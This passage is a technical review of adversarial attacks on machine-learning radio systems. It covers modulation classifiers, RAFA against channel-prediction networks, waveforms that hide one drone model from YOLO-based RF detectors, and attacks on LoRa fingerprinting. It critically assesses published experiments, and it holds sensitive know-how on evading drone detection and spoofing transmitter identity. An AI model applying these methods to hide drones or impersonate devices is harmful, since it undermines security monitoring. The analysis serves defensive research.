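RadioML does not include the bits its signals carry, so researchers cannot use it to count bit errors. Sandler and colleagues therefore generated a second dataset with known bits and trained another copy of the network on it to more than 99 per cent accuracy. The dataset covered four families of digital modulation, with several constellation densities in each. They transmitted these signals with perturbations at a PSR of −14 dB, or 4 per cent of the signal's power. The perturbations lowered the classifier's accuracy substantially, but noise of the same power did not.

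Averaged over all modulations, the perturbations raised the BER by less than 1 per cent compared with equally strong noise. This comparison leaves out the errors that the noise itself causes, and dense constellations such as QAM64 tolerate little disturbance at −14 dB. If the figure means percentage points, an increase close to 1 would also matter on a link without error correction, since it would mean almost ten more wrong bits per thousand.

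The receiver in this test was a simple program that found the timing and phase by comparing the recording with a copy of the transmitted signal. This gave it an advantage over a real receiver, which has only a short known section at the start of a packet to compare against, but unlike a modern receiver, it could not correct for reflections. The measured error rates are therefore more useful for comparing perturbations with noise than for predicting how a working link would perform.

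### A separate transmitter

The team also tried the "cover" arrangement, which they call smart jamming. They imagine a swarm of drones in which one drone carries a software-defined radio and broadcasts perturbations for the others, whose simpler radios cannot alter their own waveforms.

Only two radios were available, so one both sent and received the RadioML signals through separate antennas, while the other sent the perturbations. Random delays kept the two transmissions from being synchronized. The perturbations were only moderately less effective than when a single radio sent both the signals and the perturbations.

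This result is better than one would expect from the simulations of Kim and colleagues, probably because the channel in the room rotated the whole recording by one angle instead of rotating each sample by a different angle, and the perturbation was designed to work at any angle.

In the drone example, the attacker would also depend less on guessing distances correctly. The attack that Sinha and Soysal simulated could fail if the receiver was further away than the attacker assumed, because the perturbation arrived too weak. If the covering drone flies close to the others and the eavesdropper is a kilometre away, distance weakens both transmissions almost equally. Fading could still make their strengths differ.

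The low bit error rate came from the single-transmitter test. The smart-jamming test used the RadioML signals, whose bits are unknown, so it did not show that friendly communication would still work.

### What the laboratory made easier

Sandler and colleagues synchronized the two radios' clocks with a cable to remove frequency errors, which they considered outside the scope of the work, but an eavesdropper has no such cable. If two clocks differ by one part in a million, the radios' frequencies at 5 GHz differ by 5 kHz, and the received signal's phase rotates by about half a circle during a recording of 1,024 samples. The random rotations in the design do not account for this gradual change, because each applied one fixed angle to a whole recording. In simulations by Flowers and colleagues, a rotation of 46 degrees over a much shorter recording was enough to weaken an attack.

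The attacker also had access to the classifier, because the team calculated the perturbations on the same trained network that later labelled the received signals. The team did not try a surrogate network. The radio test therefore shows that a perturbation can survive physical transmission, but gives no evidence that a sender could design one against an unknown interception system.

The researchers also simulated a weak or distant link by adding Gaussian noise after the perturbation. As the noise grew, both kinds of universal perturbation, which a radio can apply in real time, lost all their effect, and the network did no worse than on unperturbed signals with the same noise. PGD perturbations, which take too long to calculate in real time, still worked when the noise was as strong as they were. At a PSR of −14 dB, noise reaches that strength at an SNR of 14 dB, which is still good reception.

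The sender also had little control over which wrong label resulted. Sandler and colleagues calculated targeted perturbations for each of the 24 labels, again without transmitting them. The universal and class-specific versions pushed signals towards the same few labels whatever the target. The most common was an analogue form of amplitude modulation, and QAM128 was second but much less common.

A sender therefore could not count on making BPSK look like QPSK, for instance. An eavesdropper might also become suspicious if many signals suddenly received the same unlikely label. PGD produced the intended label far more often, though some modulations were much easier to disguise or imitate than others. BPSK was among the easier ones to disguise, whereas the untargeted attack by Hameed and colleagues mostly failed against it.

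### The Low-Interception Waveform

Xie and colleagues, at the China Academy of Space Technology and Xiangtan University, tailored the perturbation to each signal. At each step, their algorithm turns the perturbation further towards the gradient, then makes it 5 per cent smaller if the network already misclassifies the signal and 5 per cent larger if it does not. On stored signals with the same 24 modulations, 100 steps cut the accuracy of a ResNet from about 94 per cent to almost zero, at a PSR of only about −20 dB.

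These finely adjusted perturbations worked poorly under channel noise. The researchers suggest that the perturbations were too small and too specific to the exact samples. They got the best results by stopping after 10 steps and multiplying the perturbation by ten, which raises its power by 20 dB. Ten steps of 5 per cent can only bring its size to between 0.6 and 1.6 times the starting value, so this version does little to search for the smallest perturbation. At a PSR of about −10 dB, it kept accuracy down to about 15 per cent over a range of simulated noise levels.

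The next simulation rounded the samples to 8 bits, as radio hardware often does. Accuracy on unperturbed signals fell to about 80 per cent, and accuracy on perturbed ones rose to about 22 per cent. Finally, the team sent the signals through a software-defined radio. At high SNR, the network recognised about 80 per cent of the unperturbed signals and about 15 per cent of the perturbed ones, compared with 4 per cent for guessing.

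This is a large effect on real equipment, but the paper describes the equipment only briefly. It gives no distance and does not mention antennas, so the signals may have travelled through a cable. The researchers joined the perturbed signals end to end, transmitted them, and cut the recording back into the original pieces, so each piece reached the classifier with its perturbation aligned. An eavesdropper would start at an arbitrary point in the signal.

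The attacker again knew the network. Xie and colleagues also did not measure the BER, although they present the waveform as harmless to the friendly receiver. At −10 dB, the perturbation has 2.5 times the power that Sandler's team used in their BER test, and it would probably cause many errors on dense constellations.

### Unknown clocks and an overheard channel

*Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RAFA, short for Radio Frequency Attack, which works without a shared clock. The attacker has one antenna and no link to either of the radios it disturbs. RAFA targets neural networks that help with communication or locate a device, not ones that label signals. It is relevant because any covering transmitter would face the same problems of timing, frequency and channel.

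The main target was FIRE, a network that helps a base station aim its signal at a phone. To do this, the base station must know the channel to the phone, and FIRE predicts it from the phone's own transmissions. These spread their information over many narrow frequencies called subcarriers. If the attacker sends a value $v_i$ on subcarrier $i$, the base station receives

$$v_i\,e^{j\phi}\,e^{-j2\pi f_i\Delta t}\,h_i+g_i$$

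where $h_i$ is the channel and $g_i$ is noise. The difference between the clocks rotates all the subcarriers by the same angle $\phi$. A delay of $\Delta t$ rotates each one in proportion to its frequency $f_i$. The attacker can't know $\phi$ or $\Delta t$, so at each step the program draws ten random combinations of them and changes the perturbation in the direction that raises the average loss. The finished perturbation then works reasonably well for most offsets.

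The attacker estimates $h_i$ from the signals that the base station regularly broadcasts, which also reveal the channel in the other direction. The attacker corrects for the base station's transmit power, which it can find in public filings.

Liu and colleagues tested this in a laboratory measuring 10 by 7 metres, with a four-antenna Wi-Fi router as the base station. The client, another software-defined radio, stood in 16 different positions, some out of the attacker's sight. FIRE's predictions normally had an SNR of 17.8 dB, which here means the ratio of the true channel to the prediction error. RAFA lowered this by 4.1 dB on average, about twice as much as either Gaussian noise or an ordinary universal perturbation. RAFA's perturbation averaged less than 5 per cent of the client's signal power, a PSR of about −13 dB.

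To find which part of the design mattered most, the researchers removed each part in turn and repeated the attack on the recorded data. Removing the allowance for timing and frequency offsets reduced the damage to FIRE by only 7.5 per cent, probably because FIRE corrects some of these offsets itself. Removing the channel estimate reduced the damage by 59.5 per cent, which would leave a drop of about 1.6 dB, no more than ordinary noise caused.

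The offsets mattered far more against DLoc, a network that locates a device from the signals at four routers. Designing the attack without them reduced its effect by 73.4 per cent. This second experiment was a simulation based on recorded channels.

A sender trying to evade an interception receiver could use only part of this design. Averaging over random offsets requires nothing from the receiver, so it might compensate for the lack of a clock cable in an attack on a modulation classifier, though Sandler's team did not test this. The sender could not estimate the channel, because an interception receiver transmits nothing.

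Where an estimate is possible, it must also remain valid while the attacker calculates the perturbation. RAFA took between 13 and 30 seconds to do this, so the method suits stationary equipment.

### Other hardware, and the missing outdoor test

In the Worcester Polytechnic Institute dissertation *Securing Physical Layer Passband Signals Via Machine Learning*, McClintick (2021) attacked a modulation classifier using two software-defined radios. Strong gradient-sign perturbations reduced its precision to the level of guessing, but a coaxial cable connected the radios, so the signals never crossed open space. A University of Houston thesis, *Practical implementation of modulation classification and adversarial attacks*, classified signals over the air and added an adversary that used FGSM against three networks. The networks had to distinguish only BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and QAM16. The abstract reports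 significant falls in accuracy but gives no figures.

*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022) also describes its hardware experiment as a first. A preprint, *Hacking the Waveform* (2020), reported the experiment before Sandler's paper appeared. But the team used the radios against a transmitter-identification network and attacked a modulation classifier only in simulation. In the simulation, a separate transmitter cut the classifier's accuracy from 60 per cent to about a third of that without fading, and to about half of that with fading at high SNR.

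Recent work on modulation classifiers has mostly used stored data. In 2025, Wen and colleagues left the effect of fading to future research, and in 2026 Liu and colleagues tested their denoising defence on the RadioML signals. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* takes up the idea of one perturbation per modulation. It describes a network trained to generate perturbations that should withstand the channel and contain little of the high-frequency power that a receiver's filter would remove.

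The newer hardware experiments have other targets. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that finds drones in images of the radio spectrum. Magmaw, a 2025 attack described by Security Boulevard (2025), uses a software-defined radio to send universal perturbations in real time against communication systems built on machine learning.

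There appears to be no published test of a perturbation against a modulation classifier at outdoor distances. The longest distance given in these papers for such a test is 16 feet. Outdoors, a reflection from a building can easily travel 300 metres further than the direct signal. In a 10 MHz band, it would arrive about ten samples late and mix different parts of the perturbation together. Sandler's perturbations allowed for an unknown rotation but not for this mixing.

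## Hiding one type of drone from radio detectors

A modulation classifier receives a signal that earlier processing has found and isolated. Many drone detectors find and identify the signal in one step, so an attack can make a drone disappear from the operator's screen instead of mislabeling it. In a paper revised in January 2026, Gazit and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel used a real transmitter to try to hide one model of drone while the detector kept reporting the others.

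### Drones as boxes in a picture

The detector turns a recording of a whole radio band into a spectrogram, a picture of signal strength against time and frequency like those in the radar attacks. In the Ben-Gurion experiments, the receiver took 122.88 million samples a second around 2.45 GHz, in a band that drones share with Wi-Fi. The software cut the recording into stretches of 1,024 samples, measured the strength at 1,024 frequencies in each, and set 1,024 stretches side by side. Each picture covers about 8.5 milliseconds, with columns lasting 8.3 microseconds and rows spanning 120 kHz. Each burst from a drone appears as a bright rectangle because it fills a range of frequencies for a period of time.

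An object detector, a type of network developed for photographs, then draws boxes around the rectangles. The best-known family is YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). For each picture, the detector produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 for every drone model in its training data. The software drops boxes with confidence below a threshold, and where several boxes overlap, it keeps only the one with the highest confidence.

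Bounding boxes help when several signals share a band. *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025* (2026) used YOLOv8 and another object detector to separate sources of interference with satellite navigation, so that later software could work out the modulation, bandwidth and power of each. A simpler design gives the whole picture one label. *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments* (2024) trained a network of this kind on laboratory recordings with added noise and found that it still worked in a field test. The paper suggested object detection for finer predictions.

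### From the picture back to the waveform

An attacker who could edit the spectrogram might simply paint over the drone. A second transmitter can only add a signal to what the drone sends. Let $S$ be the drone's contribution to one cell of the picture, $D$ the perturbation's, and $\theta$ the phase angle between them. The strength of the cell is then

$$|S+D|=\sqrt{|S|^2+|D|^2+2|S||D|\cos\theta}$$

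If the perturbation is 10 dB weaker than the drone in that cell, $|D|$ is about 0.32 of $|S|$, and the result lies between 0.68 and 1.32 of the original amplitude. To darken the cell, the attacker would have to match the opposite of the drone's phase, which depends on the data the drone is sending and on both channels. Even a perfect match would leave about two thirds of the amplitude. The attack can therefore roughen the rectangle and add faint marks around it, but it can't erase it. The picture shows strength on a logarithmic scale, so these marks stand out in the empty parts of the band despite their low power.

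The radar method of Ma, Zhu and colleagues traced the gradient back only to the transform, so the final waveform could be approximate. Gazit and colleagues trace it one step further, to the IQ samples. Every operation between the samples and the detector's confidence has a usable gradient, so their program can adjust the samples directly. Its output is already a waveform that a radio can send, within the limits of its hardware.

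The waveform has 65,536 samples and lasts 0.53 milliseconds. The transmitter repeats it without pause, so sixteen copies fill one picture. Sandler and colleagues calculated a universal perturbation for each modulation, and here the program calculates one for each drone model. It limits the waveform to a PSR of −10 dB. At every training step, it also shifts the waveform by a random number of samples before adding it to a recording, because the attacker cannot know when the detector will start a new picture.

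Spectrograms are also barely changed by the frequency errors that Sandler's team removed by connecting the two radios' clocks with a cable. If the clocks differ by ten parts in a million, the perturbation arrives about 25 kHz off frequency, which is a fifth of the frequency range covered by one row of the spectrogram.

### One model missing, the others still on the screen

If a detector suddenly loses every drone in the area, or misses a friendly drone flown as a check, its operator has good reason to suspect jamming or a fault. If only one drone model disappears, the screen looks the same as on a day when nobody is flying that model. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) made the same argument for photographs, saying that a perturbation that causes errors in every class makes the network fail so obviously that users notice.

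They also found that a universal perturbation calculated using only the targeted classes reduced accuracy on the others too. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they targeted five, and accuracy fell from 65 to 2 per cent on those five and from 70 to 17 per cent on the other 95. When they added a separate loss for the other classes, the attack did less damage to them, with accuracy falling only to 53 per cent, but it was also weaker on the five targets, where accuracy fell to about 16 per cent.

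The drone attack uses the same idea. Let $p_i$ be the detector's confidence that box $i$ contains the target model, counting only boxes that match one of the target's real transmissions. Let $q_{j,c}$ be its confidence that box $j$ contains some other model $c$ before the attack, and $q'_{j,c}$ the same confidence under attack. The program reduces

$$L=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\big[-\log(1-p_i)\big]+2\operatorname*{mean}_{j,c}\big|q'_{j,c}-q_{j,c}\big|$$

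A box with a confidence of 0.9 in the target adds 2.3 to the first term, while a box with a confidence of 0.1 adds only 0.1, so the program mainly lowers the confidence of the boxes where the detector is most certain of the target. The second term penalises any change in the confidence for other drone models. It also applies to the boxes around the target, which discourages the easy solution of making the detector label the target as a different drone.

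Gazit and colleagues do not report a version without the second term, so its contribution is unknown. Selectivity may be easier to achieve with radio signals than with photographs. The other drones were usually on other channels, which appear in other rows of the picture, so a waveform that concentrated its power near the target's channel would have affected them little even without the second term.

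### Results on stored recordings

The researchers recorded four DJI models (Mavic 2 Zoom, Mavic Pro, Mavic Air and Matrice 600) one at a time in a shielded room, then mixed the recordings in software to imitate a busy band. They used 40 per cent of the data to train the detectors under attack and another 40 per cent to train surrogates. To calculate the perturbation, they recorded the target drone again in an ordinary, noisy setting and mixed in the other three on random channels.

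The table gives each detector's average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom. This score summarises how many of the drone's transmissions the detector finds and how many false alarms it raises, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. Faster R-CNN is an older design than the four versions of YOLO.

| Attacker calculated the waveform on | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
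|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no attack) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| (random noise instead) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| the detector itself | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| one surrogate of the same architecture | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| surrogates of all five architectures | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| surrogates of the other four architectures | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

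When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the detector missed almost all of the drone's transmissions. Without that knowledge, the detectors still found a good share of them. Against every detector, a waveform made using surrogates of all five architectures was more effective than one made using a single surrogate of the detector's own architecture. A waveform made using surrogates of only the other four architectures was less effective than the single-surrogate waveform against three of the five detectors, about as effective against YOLOv11, and clearly more effective only against YOLOv9. The detectors could still find the other three drones, but somewhat less well. The average score for those drones was between 0.96 and 0.99 without an attack, between 0.92 and 0.98 with the surrogate-based waveforms, and as low as 0.81 when the attacker had full knowledge.

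Results for the other models varied a good deal, although Gazit and colleagues describe them as typically similar. With surrogates of all five architectures, the Mavic Air's score ranged from 0.04 to 0.80, depending on the detector. The attack had little effect on the Mavic Pro's scores on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which remained at 0.90 and 0.92. On YOLOv5, it hurt detection of the other drones, which scored 0.84, more than detection of the Mavic Pro, the drone it was meant to hide.

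All of these "unknown" detectors were trained on the same recordings as the surrogates, made with the same drones and receiver. Each pair probably also started from the same pretrained network. A real defender's data would differ more. *Compact convolutional neural networks for AI-based drone detection system* (2026) describes public labelled recordings of drones as extremely scarce, and its detector uses private ones. The high scores before the attack are also partly due to the small number of drone models and the clean recordings. In *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones recorded in flight from another drone, three networks identified the correct drone model out of 13 from its spectrogram only 52 to 61 per cent of the time.

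### Results in an office

In the over-the-air test, the team transmitted the waveform it had calculated on surrogates of all five architectures, and placed the drones 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiving antenna. The target was again the Mavic 2 Zoom. The ranges below span the results for the five detectors.

| Distance | Target's signals missed, no attack | Target's signals missed, attack | Other drones' signals missed, no attack | Other drones' signals missed, attack |
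|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.3–14.7% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 1.7–9.4% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 1.1–12.3% | 3.3–18.3% |

The attack did better through the air than on stored data, but the two tests used different measures. Average precision takes in every threshold, so a box with a confidence of 0.2 still adds to the detector's score. In the office, the team fixed the threshold at 0.4 and counted everything below it as missed. A signal also counted as missed if no box overlapped it well enough, though an operator might still have seen an alarm. Lowering the threshold could probably recover some of the hidden drones, but it would also cause more false alarms.

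The attack had little effect on the detection of other drones. The largest increase in the share missed was about 12 percentage points, for YOLOv11 at 5 metres. Faster R-CNN missed fewer of the other drones under attack than without it at every distance. Differences of several points can evidently arise from variation between recordings.

The radio test in the office did not include random noise as a control. Based on the stored-data test, noise of the same power would have been unlikely to hide the drone, but the radio test cannot confirm this.

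How well the drone would stay hidden also depends on how many detections the system needs before it raises an alarm. A receiver that processes everything makes about 117 pictures a second. If it misses 87.5 per cent of the target's signals, it still detects one in eight, so a system that raises an alarm after a few detections would find the drone almost at once. The attack hides the drone only when the miss rate is at or very near 100 per cent, as it was in most of the results for the YOLO detectors.

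Testing at three distances revealed little about range, because the researchers adjusted the transmitter's power until the perturbation arrived at the level used in the digital tests. An attacker cannot measure that level at somebody else's antenna. Carrying the transmitter on the drone, as in Sandler's drone example, would solve this but would put it right beside the drone's receiver, which has to pick up faint commands from a distant controller. The waveform could drown out those commands if it overlapped them in frequency. A transmitter on the ground would avoid this, but the PSR at the detector would change whenever the drone moved.

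The drones in the test were switched on but idle, and the target stayed on one agreed channel. A drone in flight moves and may hop between frequencies, so its waveform would have to follow the hops or cover the whole band. The paper does not measure whether the control or video link still worked under the perturbation. Its conclusion describes the results as a proof of concept and lists the office setting, the idle drones and the fixed distances as limits. No other group appears to have published a reply or repeated the experiment.

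### The detectors in use in 2026

Much of the equipment in service works differently from the detectors in these tests. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*, radio sensors measure a signal's frequency, bandwidth, power, modulation and timing, and compare them with a library of known drones. Several antennas together can locate the drone or its controller. Installations may add radar, cameras or microphones, which this kind of radio perturbation would not affect. Commercial neural networks need not rely on pictures alone. DeepSig's *OmniSIG Datasheet April 2024* (2024) advertises a classifier that combines time and frequency features and also reports signals it cannot identify. *Using OmniSIG SDK to Create a Drone Detection Model* (2024), also from DeepSig, shows customers how to train their own version on small drones.

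A detector that also reports unknown signals could weaken the attack. The Australian manufacturer DroneShield released a detection engine of this kind in July 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection*, it picks up every emission before comparing it with known drones. If nothing matches, the engine creates a signature for the unknown signal and shows it to the operator with a confidence estimate. A drone that the engine failed to identify might therefore still appear as an unknown emission, and so might the perturbation, which repeats exactly 1,875 times a second. DroneShield's *RfAI-3* claims "No exploitable gap" for evasion but gives no test results. The engine relies on an AI model to recognise signals typical of drones, and nobody appears to have published an adversarial test of it.

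Simple energy detection is harder to fool with a weak perturbation, because the drone's bursts keep nearly all of their power. Gazit and colleagues used an energy detector to mark the bursts in their training data. However, energy detectors are poor at telling one source from another. Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues (2026), in *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection*, built a detector from received power alone that separated working drones from background signals with 99 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each group). It then reported a drone in 30 of 60 scans in which only the controller was switched on. This error makes it harder to hide a drone, because the operator's controller can set off the alarm even if the drone itself goes undetected.

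Other drones avoid radio detectors by not using a radio link. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) cites a 19 November report by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, that Russian forces had increased their use of drones steered through a fibre-optic cable. DroneShield concedes that such drones are a real challenge for radio detection, but points out that the cable limits their range and that most drones still use radio.

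## Perturbing the input of a transmitter-identification system

In the drone experiment, the perturbation had to become a radio waveform to reach the detector. Most attacks on transmitter identification skip that step and change the data at the network's input. In the most thorough study of these attacks, led from the University of Liverpool in 2025, Ma and colleagues tried to make a classifier confuse ten LoRa transmitters. The attackers they tested ranged in knowledge from one who has the whole system to one who has to build a substitute from other radios.

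### A picture that cancels the channel

The team placed ten commercial transmitters (five LoPy4 boards and five Dragino shields) two metres from a software-defined radio in an office, with nothing in between. They used a second group of ten LoPy4 boards to test whether a perturbation made with one set of radios works on another. The classifiers for the first group were trained on 36,000 packets per device, recorded on four days.

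Every LoRa packet begins with eight identical chirps, each a tone that sweeps up through the 125 kHz channel in about a millisecond. Since all devices send the same chirps, any difference between two recordings comes from the hardware, the channel or noise. The software finds the start of the packet, cuts out the chirps, corrects the frequency error and scales the result to a standard power. It discards the rest of the packet so that the neural network can't learn to recognize a device by its address instead of its hardware fingerprint.

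The chirps then become a channel-independent spectrogram, a picture designed by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Scalable and Channel-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification for LoRa*. Their program first makes an ordinary spectrogram, with 63 overlapping stretches of signal and 256 frequencies in each. Let $X_{k,m}$ be what the transmitter sends at frequency $k$ in stretch $m$, flaws included, and let $H_k$ be the channel's effect at that frequency. The receiver measures $H_kX_{k,m}$. Successive stretches start only 128 microseconds apart, so the channel hardly changes between them, and dividing each stretch by the one before removes it:

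$$Q_{k,m}=10\log_{10}\left|\frac{H_kX_{k,m+1}}{H_kX_{k,m}}\right|^2=10\log_{10}\left|\frac{X_{k,m+1}}{X_{k,m}}\right|^2$$

Each value in the new picture is the change in strength, in decibels, from one stretch of signal to the next. When somebody carried the transmitters at walking pace, Shen and colleagues could identify them from ordinary spectrograms only about half the time. Using the new picture and training on artificially distorted signals raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

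Ma and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) on such pictures. All three identified more than 92 per cent of packets correctly on every day tested.

### With the network in hand

An attacker with full knowledge could use PGD at a PSR of −30 dB to cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 97.6 to 5.2 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten devices. Gaussian noise of the same power had hardly any effect.

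The paper also gives success rates of 96.2 per cent for PGD and 87.2 per cent for FGSM at −54 dB. These don't fit well with the first result. An accuracy of 5.2 per cent means a success rate of 94.8 per cent, which is lower than the PGD rate at −54 dB, although the paper states that success rises with PSR. One of the figures may be a mistake, but either would mean that the system almost always fails under attack.

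Forcing a particular wrong label took more power. When the target was device 7, the network assigned 21 per cent of packets to it at −30 dB, 72 per cent at −25 dB and 98.9 per cent at −5 dB. These rates count every packet labelled as device 7, so if the test included that device's own packets, about 10 per cent counted as successes before the attack began. Other targets also worked at −5 dB. For example, when the target was device 3, the network assigned 85 per cent of device 1's packets to it.

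Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got similar results in an earlier experiment with the same mix of devices, described in *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*. They used a smaller convolutional network and trained it on only 900 packets per device. PGD cut the network's accuracy from 98.4 to 1.4 per cent at a PSR of −35 dB. At −25 dB, targeted PGD made the network identify 93.2 per cent of packets as coming from device 7. The later network resisted the targeted attack somewhat better at −25 dB, perhaps because it was larger and had forty times as much training data.

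The 2023 study also added artificial noise to its very clean recordings, which had an SNR of about 70 dB. With the perturbation fixed at −40 dB, PGD misled the GRU on 42 per cent of packets at an SNR of 50 dB and on 91 per cent at 20 dB. In the modulation experiments, noise usually weakened the attack. The results may differ because an attacker with direct access can calculate the perturbation with the noise already in the signal. Ma and colleagues infer that an attacker should wait for poor reception, but this may hold only for an attacker with direct access.

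### One perturbation for every packet

FGSM and PGD need the packet in advance, so the 2025 study used universal perturbations for its more realistic tests. These were less effective than perturbations tailored to each packet, as was also the case against modulation classifiers. At −40 dB and with full knowledge, the universal perturbation succeeded on about 80 per cent of packets against the LSTM and 60 per cent against the GRU, while tailored perturbations succeeded on close to 100 per cent.

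Ma and colleagues then tested an attacker without access to the victim's data or network. They recorded a separate set of packets and trained surrogate networks of the same three types, with fewer or smaller layers. A universal perturbation made this way misled the LSTM on 88.2 per cent of packets at −30 dB. However, the new packets came from the same ten radios, so the victim's data were unknown to the attacker only in a narrow sense.

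The LSTM was also an easy target. An attack on the convolutional network needed a PSR of −16 dB, 25 times the power used against the LSTM, to succeed 84 per cent of the time, even when the attacker used that same network to make the perturbation.

### Why success stops at 90 per cent

As the PSR rose, the success rate of universal perturbations levelled off at 90 per cent. By then the network was giving every packet the same label. A tenth of the packets really did come from the device with that label, so the network was still right about those. With $N$ equally active devices, an attack that collapses onto one label can't do better than

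$$1-\frac{1}{N}$$

which is 50 per cent for two devices and 99 per cent for a hundred.

A watchful operator could notice this without any signal processing, because nine radios would seem to stop transmitting at once while the tenth seemed to send ten times as many packets as usual. Untargeted PGD is less conspicuous in this respect because its wrong labels were spread over all the devices.

The collapse would also be harder to spot if only one radio used the perturbation. The system would attribute that radio's packets to another device, and everything else would look normal. But the sender could not choose which device, and if the network assigned the packets the sender's own label, the perturbation would achieve nothing. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attacker could probably use a universal perturbation to impersonate any device. Their experiment does not support this, because it counted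 any wrong label as a success, and at high power the network produced only one label.

Fingerprinting networks sometimes give two devices the same label even without an attack. When Shen and colleagues turned the transmitters' antennas from vertical to horizontal, their system labelled nearly all packets from device 36 as device 33. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports a consistent pattern in which a network often mistakes a device for one specific other device when conditions change. It also reports that an outsider can exploit these mistakes to get into the system. An operator who saw one radio labelled as another might therefore blame a moved antenna, though that would be harder to believe if ten radios were all labelled as one.

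### Other networks, other radios

The Liverpool team used each of six networks to make a universal perturbation, then tested each perturbation on all six to see how much the choice of surrogate matters. The table gives the percentage of perturbed packets that misled each network. CNN stands for the convolutional networks, and 2 marks the reduced versions.

| Perturbation made on | CNN1 | CNN2 | LSTM1 | LSTM2 | GRU1 | GRU2 |
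|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 90 | 57 | 81 | 80 | 74 | 65 |
| CNN2 | 52 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 75 | 69 |
| LSTM1 | 68 | 67 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| LSTM2 | 79 | 49 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 87 |
| GRU1 | 78 | 73 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| GRU2 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Perturbations transferred between LSTMs and GRUs with almost no loss of effectiveness, but less well between those networks and the convolutional ones. In the worst case, an LSTM perturbation misled a convolutional network on only 49 per cent of packets. Ma and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity between the architectures, but that doesn't explain the results for the two convolutional networks. These differ by only two layers, yet perturbations made for one misled the other less often than most of the LSTM and GRU perturbations did. The paper gives no PSR for these tests, so some of the variation may come from differences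 in power.

Perturbations from August 2022 still worked about as well in January 2023, so an attacker would not have to keep making new ones.

Timing within the packet mattered more. The team simulated an attacker who uses the first two chirps to synchronise, loses up to another millisecond, and perturbs only the remaining signal. This attack was less effective than perturbing all eight chirps but more effective than transmitting without synchronisation. Raising the PSR recovered much of the lost effectiveness.

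The last test combined these handicaps. The team generated the perturbation using a GRU trained on the first group of radios, then applied it with the delayed start to a convolutional network trained on the second group, with packets recorded on three other days. At −18 dB, it misled the network on 81.7 per cent of packets, although the paper's conclusion gives 80.5 per cent. Noise of the same power misled it on about 0.4 per cent.

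This result is the basis for the paper's claim that the attack works with almost no prior knowledge of the victim. The attacker lacked the victim's radios, packets and network, but knew exactly how the victim turns a signal into a picture, used the same LoRa settings, and trained on a group of radios half of which were the same model as the victim's. The same type of receiver, apparently the same unit, recorded both the attacker's and the victim's radios. *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) treats control of the victim's receiver as a separate advantage, because every receiver adds its own flaws to a recording. Someone working against an eavesdropper would not have this advantage.

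### What the decibels measure

All of these tests added the perturbation $v$ to the finished picture $x$ and fed $x+v$ to the network. The PSR therefore compares two grids of decibel differences, neither of which was transmitted. At a PSR of −30 dB, the typical change to a value in the picture is about 3 per cent of the typical value.

The radio power needed for such a change depends on the picture's typical value, even when the PSR in the picture is the same. If the typical value is 10 dB, the typical change is 0.32 dB. To strengthen one cell of the underlying spectrogram by that much, an attacker would have to add a signal about 29 dB weaker than the one already there, with its phase perfectly matched. If the typical value is 1 dB, the typical change is 0.032 dB, and the added signal could be about 49 dB weaker than the existing one.

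The pattern of the changes also matters, because each value is a difference between neighbouring stretches. To raise all 62 values in a row by 0.32 dB, the transmitter would have to strengthen each stretch by 0.32 dB more than the last, making the signal nearly 20 dB stronger than the original by the end of the row. If the changes instead alternate between up and down, the PSR is the same but no stretch has to change by more than 0.32 dB.

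The −30 dB in this study therefore can't be compared with the −10 or −20 dB of the modulation experiments, and it isn't evidence that fingerprints are a hundred times easier to disturb. Ma and colleagues point out that the clean and perturbed pictures look alike. This shows that the perturbation did little to the picture, but not, as they suggest, that it did little to the signal.

### From the picture to a radio signal

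To attack the same system by radio, a program would have to adjust IQ samples. It could backpropagate the gradient through the logarithm, the division and the transform, as the drone attack did with an ordinary spectrogram. Because the stretches overlap, every sample affects more than one column of the picture, so the program would have to find a single waveform that works for all the columns.

The receiver's corrections complicate the attack because the added signal can shift the receiver's estimates of the packet's start time and frequency offset. An error in either estimate changes the classifier's input. *Hacking the Waveform* addresses the general problem by including the channel, the receiver's processing, and a limit on bit errors in the calculation of the added signal.

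The division by neighbouring stretches has an odd consequence here. Let $D_{k,m}$ be the transmitted perturbation and $G_k$ its channel. Ignoring noise, the picture becomes
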